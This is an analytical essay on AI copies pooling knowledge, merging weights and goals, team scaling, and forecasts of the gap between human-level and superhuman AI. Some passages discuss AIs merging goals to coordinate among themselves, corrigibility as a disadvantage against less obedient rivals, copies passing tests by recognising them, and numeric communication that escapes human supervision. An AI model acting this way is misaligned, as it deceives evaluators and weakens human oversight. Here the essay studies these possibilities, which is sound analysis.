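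*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned from seven specialists in this way, with each task going to the specialist in its subject. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with two teachers, one trained for reasoning and work as an agent, and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

The student can only learn what comes up in its tasks, and *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* notes that the teachers' ability limits how capable the student can become. The paper still finds that distillation preserves specialist skills better than merging weights, though it takes more computation. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the student also finds it harder to use a teacher's marks when the two give high probability to different next words at the same point in a text.

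Written notes, like those in the household-device experiments, are much simpler. They work between unrelated models, and people can read them. But they leave out whatever the writer did not think to mention or could not put into words, and every reader has to spend time and memory on them.

Copies might be able to exchange their internal states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, instead of words. The largest K2-Horizon model represents each token at each layer with 6,144 numbers, or about 98,000 bits at 16 bits per number. A written token is one choice out of about 250,000, which is only about 18 bits. The internal state could therefore carry up to about 5,500 times as much information, although a lot of it is probably redundant.

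However, only a model that uses these numbers in the same way can interpret them, and that is normally a copy or a closely related model. The exchange also leaves the receiving model's weights unchanged, so the model loses the knowledge once the state is deleted. People would also find it harder to supervise copies that communicated in numbers than copies that wrote to one another in English.

### Joining human minds

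Brains have none of these shortcuts, but *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) examines what it would take to join them. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 million to 250 million nerve fibres, and surgery that cuts these fibres appears to leave two separate conscious minds in one head. Sotala and Valpola suggest that connecting two brains might, conversely, combine two minds into one. They guess that this would take at least millions of connections, whereas one of the more advanced implants they cite had 96 electrodes.

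Directly connected brains would probably share a single train of thought. Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that could link to other people's. The brain would have to learn to interpret the exocortex's signals, much as it adapts when people learn new skills or recover from an injury. This would probably take months or years. Once people had adapted, strangers could connect at once if every exocortex had the same interface.

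AI systems with a common ancestor start with something like that shared interface because their units already have matching roles. They can therefore skip the slowest part of the process. Unrelated AI models are more like two human brains, whose internal signals have no shared meaning.

Sotala and Valpola also explain why someone might want to merge minds rather than just communicate well. Suppose a pattern in economics resembles one in physics, but only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. An economist and a physicist could find the resemblance by talking only if they already suspected that the subject was worth discussing. A merged mind might notice it without that suspicion. A language model trained on both subjects already has some of this advantage without merging.

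### Combining goals

Two AI systems could have the same knowledge but different goals. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that they might resolve this conflict much more easily than people can. They could become a single agent by combining their utility functions, which are formulas that score every outcome by how much an agent values it.

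In the simplest case, the joint agent gives AI 1's score a weight of *w* and AI 2's score the rest:

*U* = *w* × *u*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *u*₂

Suppose the two AIs have three options:

| Option | Worth to AI 1 | Worth to AI 2 | Joint score, equal weights | Joint score, AI 1 weighted 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 7 | **7** | 7 |

With equal weights, the joint agent chooses C. If the AIs fought instead, with an even chance of either winning and imposing its favourite, each could expect only 5, even before subtracting any losses from the fight, so both gain by merging. The joint agent chooses C for any *w* between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, one AI gets everything it wants and the other gets nothing.

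Dai concludes that AIs able to merge their goals would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Hanson had hoped that powerful AIs would need such laws, and that the same laws would protect the property of humans living in retirement. Dai also concludes that a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people shut it down or change it, could not merge with an AI that refused to allow this. Making AI safer in this way might therefore put it at a disadvantage against less obedient rivals.

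### Why a merger of goals is harder than it looks

The example assumes that both AIs know the numbers in the table. An AI could reveal its weights, but nobody can read a model's goals from them, and today's language models contain no separate formula for what they value. The other side could test a copy, as Shulman proposed for emulations, but the copy might recognise the test and behave well. Sotala and Valpola similarly worry that someone could build a deliberately flawed mind and send it to join an enemy group.

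Even honest AIs would have to agree on weights. Utility has no natural unit, so an AI could triple all its scores without changing its preferences. If AI 2 did this in the example, B would be worth 30 to it and C 21. With equal weights, the joint scores would be 5 for A, 15 for B and 14 for C, so AI 2 would get its favourite, B. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares.

Unequal power makes the bargaining harder. If AI 1 had an 80% chance of winning a fight, it could expect 8 from fighting and would turn down C. A lottery with equal chances of A and C would be worth 8.5 to AI 1 and 3.5 to AI 2, which is better for both than the 8 and 2 they could expect from a fight. But an agent that maximises a weighted sum would pick A or C, except at *w* = 0.7, where A and C tie. The AIs would have to write the lottery into the deal and agree on who was likely to win a fight.

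Then someone has to build the joint agent. Training can instil goals that nobody intended, which is why Salib expects AI to be wary of creating successors. Suppose that both AIs get nothing if the successor has the wrong goals. With even odds in a fight, each should prefer the merger only if

7 × (chance that the successor has the agreed goals) > 5

so the chance has to be above about 71%. The two sides could watch every step of the training together, which would make cheating harder, but they could still both lose through an honest mistake.

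If the merger did work, its great advantage over a treaty would be that neither party could betray the deal afterwards, because, as Sotala and Valpola point out, there would no longer be two parties. They expect such mergers to be easiest when the goals hardly conflict. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests might readily join one devoted to Sweden's, but would be more hesitant to join one devoted to Uganda's. Two minds might also discover a disagreement only after merging, as in Sotala and Valpola's example of two communists who merge, study communism further, and find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

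### Why merging weights does not settle the matter

People sometimes cite ordinary weight merging as evidence that AIs can already do what Dai describes. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, argues that combining two sets of weights does not reliably produce one agent that pursues a combination of both sets of values. He expects mergers that do to come only after humans are no longer in charge. Dai replied that the limits of current models are weak evidence of how easily future agents could merge their goals.

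Barnett is right about the distinction. The network that always answered zero was the average of two networks that gave the same answers as each other, so agreement between two systems does not guarantee that their weights can be merged. Merging the weights successfully does not guarantee a fair compromise either. If two models' goals depended on opposite changes to the same weights, adding the changes might cancel both goals instead of balancing them.

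Some evidence points the other way. Ilharco and colleagues made a model less toxic by subtraction, so arithmetic on weights can change how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. Beam's developers combined a teacher trained for good conduct with one trained for difficult work. But a habit of polite or harmless conversation is much simpler than a goal that an agent pursues in unfamiliar situations, and no experiment described here merged two agents with conflicting goals and tested whether the result kept to an agreed balance.

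Exact copies mostly don't need such a merger, because they start with the same learned goals. The AIs that would gain most from one would often be rivals from different companies, whose weights are the hardest to combine. They would probably have to train a new model together or settle for an ordinary agreement, which raises problems of trust.

### Where merging comes in the order

Systems below human level have had their weights and learning merged for years, but people have organised nearly all of this merging. Developers chose K2-Horizon's five specialists and wrote the program that combined them. Even in the evolutionary search, which found its own ways to combine models, people picked the models and the target tasks.

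An AI will probably be able to merge weights without human help before AI reaches human level. Free software does the arithmetic, and an agent that can fine-tune a small model, as agents did in PostTrainBench, could very likely run that software. It would also need access to the weights, which a model on a company's servers normally lacks, and a related model that had learned something useful. An AI built on a downloadable model could have both.

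AI agents already pool some of what they learn by writing notes that other copies read, without a person directing each exchange. Running a fleet that learns through shared updates is a much bigger undertaking. The AI would need a data centre's worth of connected chips, a supply of tasks and a reliable way to score the results. It would therefore have to be good at AI research and have either its owner's cooperation or a great deal of money.

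*J* could come much later for goals. Human-level AIs could negotiate a compromise, as companies and governments do, but they would be no better than skilled people at reading a neural network's goals. A binding merger of the kind Dai has in mind may not be possible until someone solves that problem.

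## Whether a group of cooperating copies would already be superhuman

Byrnes counts a large group of human-level copies as superhuman AI, but Karnofsky does not. By Byrnes's definition, the date *S* arrives as soon as someone can run such a group, so copying on that scale would end the interval between human-level and superhuman AI rather than happen during it.

### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

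In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a system could exceed human ability:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system in many very general fields.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

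*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person operating at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

A speed superintelligence comes from running a single copy of an AI on faster hardware, not from making more copies. Chalmers would not call the faster copy more intelligent.

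Copying leads most directly to a collective superintelligence, but Bostrom sets a high standard for that. In the wording of an EA Forum entry, the group has to outperform "any current cognitive system", and companies and academic fields are arguably cognitive systems too. A thousand copies of a good physicist would have to do far better than the whole physics profession, and do similarly well in many other subjects.

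If Yudkowsky is right that four chimpanzees don't match a human, no number of copies would directly amount to a quality superintelligence. But Bostrom thinks each kind of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so a group of copies might do the research that leads to a quality superintelligence. Copying would then shorten the time between human-level and superhuman AI, but not eliminate it.

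The history of science gives some reason to doubt that adding researchers is enough to speed up progress much. One member of the reading group calculated from four lists of important advances that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so total output hardly changed. This member blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot keep up with most of what others publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One who had done graphene research said each experiment was much harder than the last.

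Copies that share notes or weights might avoid many of the organisational problems. They would still face the harder discoveries.

### One AI that learns every job

Patel argues in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that copies could become superhuman together once they can learn on the job. In his view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make many small improvements. A language model, by contrast, may learn a user's preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next.

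If a model could learn as people do, its owners would put copies to work throughout the economy. One copy might learn accounting while another learned to edit videos. Unlike human workers, the copies could pool what they had learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel concludes that it "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly" without further progress in algorithms.

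An AI that only matched the best specialist in each field would not yet be superhuman. It would also have to gain something from combining the fields, such as noticing links between economics and physics, as Sotala and Valpola expect a merged mind to do. Some gain seems likely, but the argument does not establish how much.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a reply that the gain could be very large. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon:

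10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

If an AI learned as efficiently as the best human learners, one training run could contain about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt also warned that efficient learning might need much more computation than a brain uses, which would slow the process.

Patel's argument requires an AI to learn from a few examples and vague feedback, judge its own work, and add new skills without losing old ones. Systems in late 2026 don't meet these requirements, partly because retraining a model can still erase older skills. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (late November 2026), Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

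Patel originally gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave even odds of this by the end of 2028. He expected learning on the job to develop gradually, with developers fine-tuning a model on its recent work every week and eventually every day. The copies would then pool their experience after a delay, and there might be no clear date on which Patel's condition was met.

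Patel has since come to expect a different route, in which automated research speeds up AI progress. *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, a follow-up from December 2025, mocks the idea that a million copies of an AI researcher could solve the problem of learning while lacking abilities that children have, comparing it to losing money on every sale and making up for it in volume. But *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) predicts that automated research will help AI match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel changed position largely because models had made so much progress in mathematics without learning as people do.

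### Amdahl's law

Even copies that learned perfectly would have to divide their work. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much faster a job can go with more processors. If workers can do a fraction *f* of a job in parallel, *n* workers finish it faster than one by a factor of

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, and copies can split 90 days of the work among themselves. A thousand copies would finish that part in about two hours. The other 10 days of work would still take 10 days because each step depends on the one before. The whole project would therefore take about 10.1 days, which is only about 10 times as fast as one copy.

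| Share of the work that copies can divide | Speed-up with 10 copies | With 1,000 copies | With 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Faster copies would also shorten the part of the project that they cannot divide, if that part consists of thinking. If each of the thousand copies ran at ten times human speed, the project would take about a day. But if the copies spent the 10 days waiting for a training run, thinking faster would not help.

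Sotala also mentions computer scientist John Gustafson's reply to Amdahl that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. If the copies spent the same 100 days on a larger project, with 10 days of indivisible work and 90 days of parallel work, they could do about 900 times as much as one copy. For example, they might read every paper on a disease instead of a hundred. Gustafson's argument better describes what a collective superintelligence might do, but it assumes that the extra work is worth doing and that the indivisible part does not grow.

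### Teams compared with single agents

Some of the clearest evidence about when teams help comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work, both alone and in four kinds of team. Every team had the same total budget as the single agent, so its members had to share it. These are the average changes in performance compared with one agent:

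| | Isolated agents | Coordinator | Debate among equals | Coordinator and direct contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% | +75% | +73% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −3% | −5% | −2% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | −70% | −50% | −42% | −39% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide, since one agent could study regulation and news while another read a company's filings and a third looked at its operations. But in *Minecraft*, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages.

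On average across the six kinds of work, teams did about as well as single agents, but they tended to do worse than a single agent when it could complete more than about 45% of the tasks alone. The tests used models from 2025 and teams of no more than four, so the percentages may not apply to larger groups or newer models.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on much larger jobs. An agent had to build a whole program or software library, alone or with permission to delegate work to up to 20 copies. On 30 randomly chosen programs, delegation raised the share of hidden tests that GPT-6.1 Sol passed from 79.5% to 84.2%, at 2.6 times the cost. More than half of this gain came from one program. Two earlier models gained between one and two percentage points. A single agent with the same budget did at least as well as one that delegated.

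Lyu and colleagues also found that on the software libraries, GPT-5.6 Sol typically started 7 to 10 copies but finished only 1.4 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that is about the speedup expected if the copies could share only 30% of the work.

Teams helped more on hard programs, but only partly because they had more agents. On a database tool called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with copies helping. When the researchers added one sentence telling the single agent to examine the original program thoroughly first, it passed 75%. The copies had mainly done checking that the single agent had skipped. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and copies added only two percentage points.

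Across 16 hard programs, the average benefit from copies fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. This is only partly because the newer model had less room to improve. Copies also eliminated a smaller share of its failures, about 11%, compared with about 20% for the older model.

Teams did better in runs that lasted many hours. On two of three programs, they eventually overtook a single agent that had spent the same amount, though only one of the leads was clear. This was partly because a single agent with a long history tended to keep making small changes to the same code. Clearing its conversation every three hours usually made it improve faster at first, without any extra copies.

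How a team divides its work also matters. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) compares ways of building a program called cookiecutter. Versions built in sequence passed an average of 59 of 375 tests. Giving each file to a different agent took half as long but cost more, and the resulting versions passed only 47. Versions built with a method that followed the dependencies between files passed 75, and this method cost about half as much and took 40% as long as working in sequence.

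*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) reports steadier returns from a system that catches conflicting edits as agents make them. Increasing the maximum team size from two to eight raised the total cost from $199 to $429, but the cost per percentage point of performance stayed between $5 and $6. The agents' well-organised shared workspace may explain why adding more of them remained worthwhile.

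Larger groups also have more possible conversations, since *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 pairs for eight agents and 496 for 32. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups, but token use doesn't measure how good the applications were.

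Copies can reduce this overhead by sharing their findings in one place. In *AgentFugue* (2026), up to eight copies of a Qwen model searched the web to answer difficult questions and shared their findings through a central hub. Each copy became more accurate as the team grew, levelling off at about five copies. Each copy also made fewer searches as the team grew to eight, because the copies could build on one another's work.

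### Copies that make the same mistakes

People in a group can often correct one another because they know different things. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may all find the same wrong answer convincing. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds that the copies' work overlaps more as copies are added. Assigning agents different personas reduced the overlap and improved the results.

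Even different models share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right.

An invented example shows why voting can fail where checking succeeds. Suppose each copy has a 30% chance of giving the right answer to a question and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. A vote of a thousand copies will almost certainly choose the wrong answer. But if someone can recognise a right answer, ten copies are usually enough, because the chance that at least one of them finds it is

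1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

When solutions can be checked reliably, running many copies makes even a tiny chance of success useful. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing a solution, and 10,000 are almost certain to. More copies don't help if the solution depends on an idea the model would never try.

Mixing models can fill some of these gaps. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compares five models on 500 calculation problems. The models tended to fail on the same problems, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.65, where 1 would mean they always failed together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that groups of models agree on a wrong answer less often when the models are chosen to differ in how they produce answers. The benefit was modest, partly because models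 from 20 providers were quite similar. A group of copies would therefore become somewhat more reliable by adding other models, but would gain more from a good way to check the results.

Having other agents check the work also helps, though less than a perfect test would. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work mistakes caused as they spread through a team, with a single agent set at 1. Teams of isolated agents scored 17.2, while teams with a coordinator that checked results scored 4.4. Failure rates differed much less, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

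### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Teams of AI agents have done best on problems that require a large search and have a strict test for success. Lyu and colleagues cite a project in which 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns human-written code into machine instructions. The compiler could build a working core of the Linux operating system.

A far larger team worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that they do not. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents found a case where the equations "blow up".

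The agents took 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on teams of agents, Patel compares this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. Epoch AI's rate for human thought gives about 2,200 years. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, each produced about 41 tokens a second, five times the rate of a person thinking. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

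Willison reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or one for every 48,000 tokens and about three an hour from each agent. A group of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs, so most pairs could not have exchanged a private message. The agents apparently worked alone for long stretches, which kept coordination overhead low. Another model then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could verify, so the result did not depend on the agents' agreement.

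It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the number of agents. They ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI described as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI started the project after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, which gave them reason to think the remaining ones were worth attempting. Brown told Patel that parallel agents are less efficient than one agent with all the context, but can finish much sooner. He added that researchers don't yet have very good science on teams of this size.

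In mathematics, such a team already comes close to a collective superintelligence. In less than four days, it proved a result that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, although another group was reportedly close to its own proof. But mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. Nobody can verify a business strategy or a new treatment in 17 hours, and carrying out either one takes time that more copies cannot shorten. A group of human-level copies would therefore probably become superhuman in some fields well before others. If superhuman AI must be far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work, copying alone would not produce it, though the effects of copying on mathematics and software could come soon after human-level AI arrives.

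## How long the interval between human-level and superhuman AI would last

A company with the first human-level AI would probably assign many copies of it to AI research. The time until superhuman AI would then depend largely on how fast those copies could improve their own software. Bostrom's formula for the rate of improvement divides effort by resistance but gives neither a unit. Economists who study research use a model with the same structure, and its terms are easier to estimate, at least roughly.

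### Research effort and harder ideas

Let *Q* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking it gets out of a fixed set of chips. When *Q* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of equal ability, or fewer copies that are more able. If copies do nearly all the research, each doubling of quality roughly doubles the research effort. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each doubling also makes the next one harder. The model combines the two effects:

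growth rate of *Q* = *k* × *E* ÷ *Q*^*β*

where *E* is the research effort, *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *k* is a constant.

Suppose *β* is 0.8. Each doubling then takes 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much research as the one before, but the copies do twice as much research each month. The doubling therefore takes 1.74 ÷ 2 = 0.87 times as long. If *β* is 1.3, each doubling takes 2.46 times as much research and 1.23 times as long. These are the results if the first doubling takes six months:

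| | Each takes 0.87 times as long | Each takes the same time | Each takes 1.23 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| First ten together | 35 months | 5 years | 15 years |

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, any number of doublings will fit within 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. Taken literally, this means infinite quality within four years, so the model must fail at some point, perhaps because the software approaches the limit of what the chips allow. If each doubling instead takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, progress slows, though a thousandfold gain in 15 years would still be remarkable.

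Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superhuman AI. Five would take about two years if progress speeds up (0.87) and about four years if it slows down (1.23). If the gap is that small, this difference matters less than one might expect.

The length of the interval also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Six months is only slightly faster than people have managed without much help from AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, reports that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen about threefold a year, or halved every seven and a half months. If many copies could finish the first doubling in one month, every time in the table would shrink sixfold, and the limit of 46 months would become less than eight months.

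### Estimates of a short interval

The Forethought paper also estimates how fast research effort could grow. Each year, the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, and models of a given ability become about ten times as efficient to run. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AIs doing research by 25 each year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper concludes that once AI did as much research as people, it would drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. That forecast assumes companies keep buying chips and training larger models, so it isn't an estimate of what AI could achieve through software alone.

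Davidson and Houlden (2025) addressed that question in another Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assumed that AI could do all the research at an AI company and that the number of chips stayed fixed. They estimated that software would at first improve 2 to 32 times as fast as before. They were also very uncertain about how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under their assumptions, each doubling of software quality could take about 0.6 to 2.8 times as long as the last.

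They put the chance at about 60% that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in less than a year, and at about 20% that it would make more than ten years' worth in that time. Three years of recent progress took language models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. A similar jump from human level might produce superhuman AI.

The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has a shorter interval. It estimates how long each stage would take human researchers working without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work by that stage.

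| Stage | Time for human researchers | Speed-up from AI | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI that codes better than any person to AI that also does research better | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
| From there to AI far better than any human AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

The last column follows if the speed-up rises by a constant percentage with each year's worth of work. AI would then do 118 years of research in less than a year. This result depends mostly on the very large speed-ups in the last two rows. If something limited the speed-up to 25, those two stages would take about four and a half years instead of six months.

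### The limits of chips and experiments

Computing power is the most likely limit on the speed-up. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Doubling the number of copies without adding chips would produce more ideas but no more capacity to test them.

Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally:

*E* = √(thinking × experiments)

Doubling the amount of thinking without running more experiments multiplies *E* by only 1.41. If *β* is 0.8, each doubling of quality still takes 1.74 times as much research as the last, so each doubling takes 1.74 ÷ 1.41 = 1.23 times as long as the one before. Progress therefore slows down, even though the same value of *β* led to an explosion earlier.

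In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well thinking can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and computing power could easily replace each other, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they accounted for experiments on the largest models becoming much more expensive, the two could hardly replace each other.

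There are good reasons for both results. Better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, and a skilled researcher can often learn a lot from a small one. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, and the largest models keep growing. History may not settle the question, because no company in those years had millions of researchers and a fixed number of chips.

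Training also takes time. If each doubling of quality required at least one three-month training run, the first ten doublings at a ratio of 0.87 would take about 38 months instead of 35. The difference would grow with further doublings. A minimum training time would therefore rule out an explosion in the literal sense, but the interval could still be only a few years.

### Practice in the real world

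Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies have no way to let it practise most kinds of work. Reed considers this the most important obstacle, and more chips would not remove it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. An AI that improved itself in a data centre would get ever better test scores, but might be much less capable outside it.

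The internet contains a lot of writing about politics, business and war, but most of it doesn't record step by step how people did the work. Reed compares learning from such texts to learning chess from commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because a program's text is the work itself, which may be one reason AI has learned programming so quickly.

Reed argues that even if future AI learns from much less data, as people do, this won't help when there is no relevant data at all. Some information doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a new product. Simulated practice is also limited, because someone has to check that the simulation is realistic. Even in programming, according to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

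Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, so Reed plays it rarely and spends weeks beforehand planning a strategy. The plan usually stops being useful about five minutes into the game.

Yet people do well in unfamiliar jobs because they learn as they go, and an AI might do the same. Reed doubts that researchers could develop a good way for AI to learn on the job without a varied set of real problems to test it on. That is reasonable, but AI companies' customers bring them new problems every day, and many copies of an AI could gain experience at once.

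However, copies cannot speed up the feedback. A thousand copies could run a thousand shops and learn within days which prices work, but they would still have to wait years to find out whether a drug prevents heart disease. Reed's argument is therefore strongest for work with slow results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up more than particle physics or drug development.

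### How fast AI has crossed the human range

In a few fields, AI has already gone from below ordinary human ability to above the best humans. In chess, this took decades. MIT's Mac Hack program played at an amateur level in human tournaments in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years later. In Go, the last part of this progress was much faster. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, five months later.

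AlphaGo Zero covered a similar range in about a day of training, but that day doesn't include the years researchers spent developing the method. The interval would be that short only if the first human-level AI already used a method that could take it much further, as Byrnes expects.

Language models have crossed the range of human ability in some subjects within a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the best models did little better than guessing on difficult science questions in early 2023, and outscored experts with PhDs by early 2025. Clark reports that the best score on a test of reproducing the results of published research papers rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

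In about 14 months, AI went from matching the best school students in mathematics to settling a problem that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Clark describes a later project in which mathematicians had a Gemini model attempt about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and considered only one of them interesting. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, although this took 10,000 agents.

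These fields may not be typical. A computer can check a chess game or a formal proof, so developers can give AI almost unlimited practice. Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that had not been a focus of recent training, though there was too little earlier data to be sure.

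Uneven progress across fields also affects the interval's length. Suppose AI crosses the human range between 2025 and 2027 in mathematics, between 2026 and 2029 in programming, and between 2032 and 2036 in running a company. AI would not match skilled people in all three fields until 2032, and it would be far ahead of them in all three by 2036. The interval would last four years, even though AI would have entered the human range in mathematics eleven years before the interval ended. Its length would depend entirely on the slowest field, and progress in chess and mathematics is very weak evidence of how long that field would take.

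### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, uses a measure called a time horizon to compare progress across many tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in September 2028.

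The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in METR's human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current growth rate, an error that large would move the date when AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months. But the doubling time could also be wrong if METR tested stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

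Individual results can still be misleading. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, whose work Karnofsky used for his estimate of the number of copies, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But in November METR reported 27 hours, close to the original forecast. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR had switched to harder tasks, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours.

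A model that completed half of all year-long programming tasks would not necessarily be human-level. METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI that improves itself needs both skills, because it has to decide what to measure and whether an argument is good.

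Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared an extrapolation of METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models in early September. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

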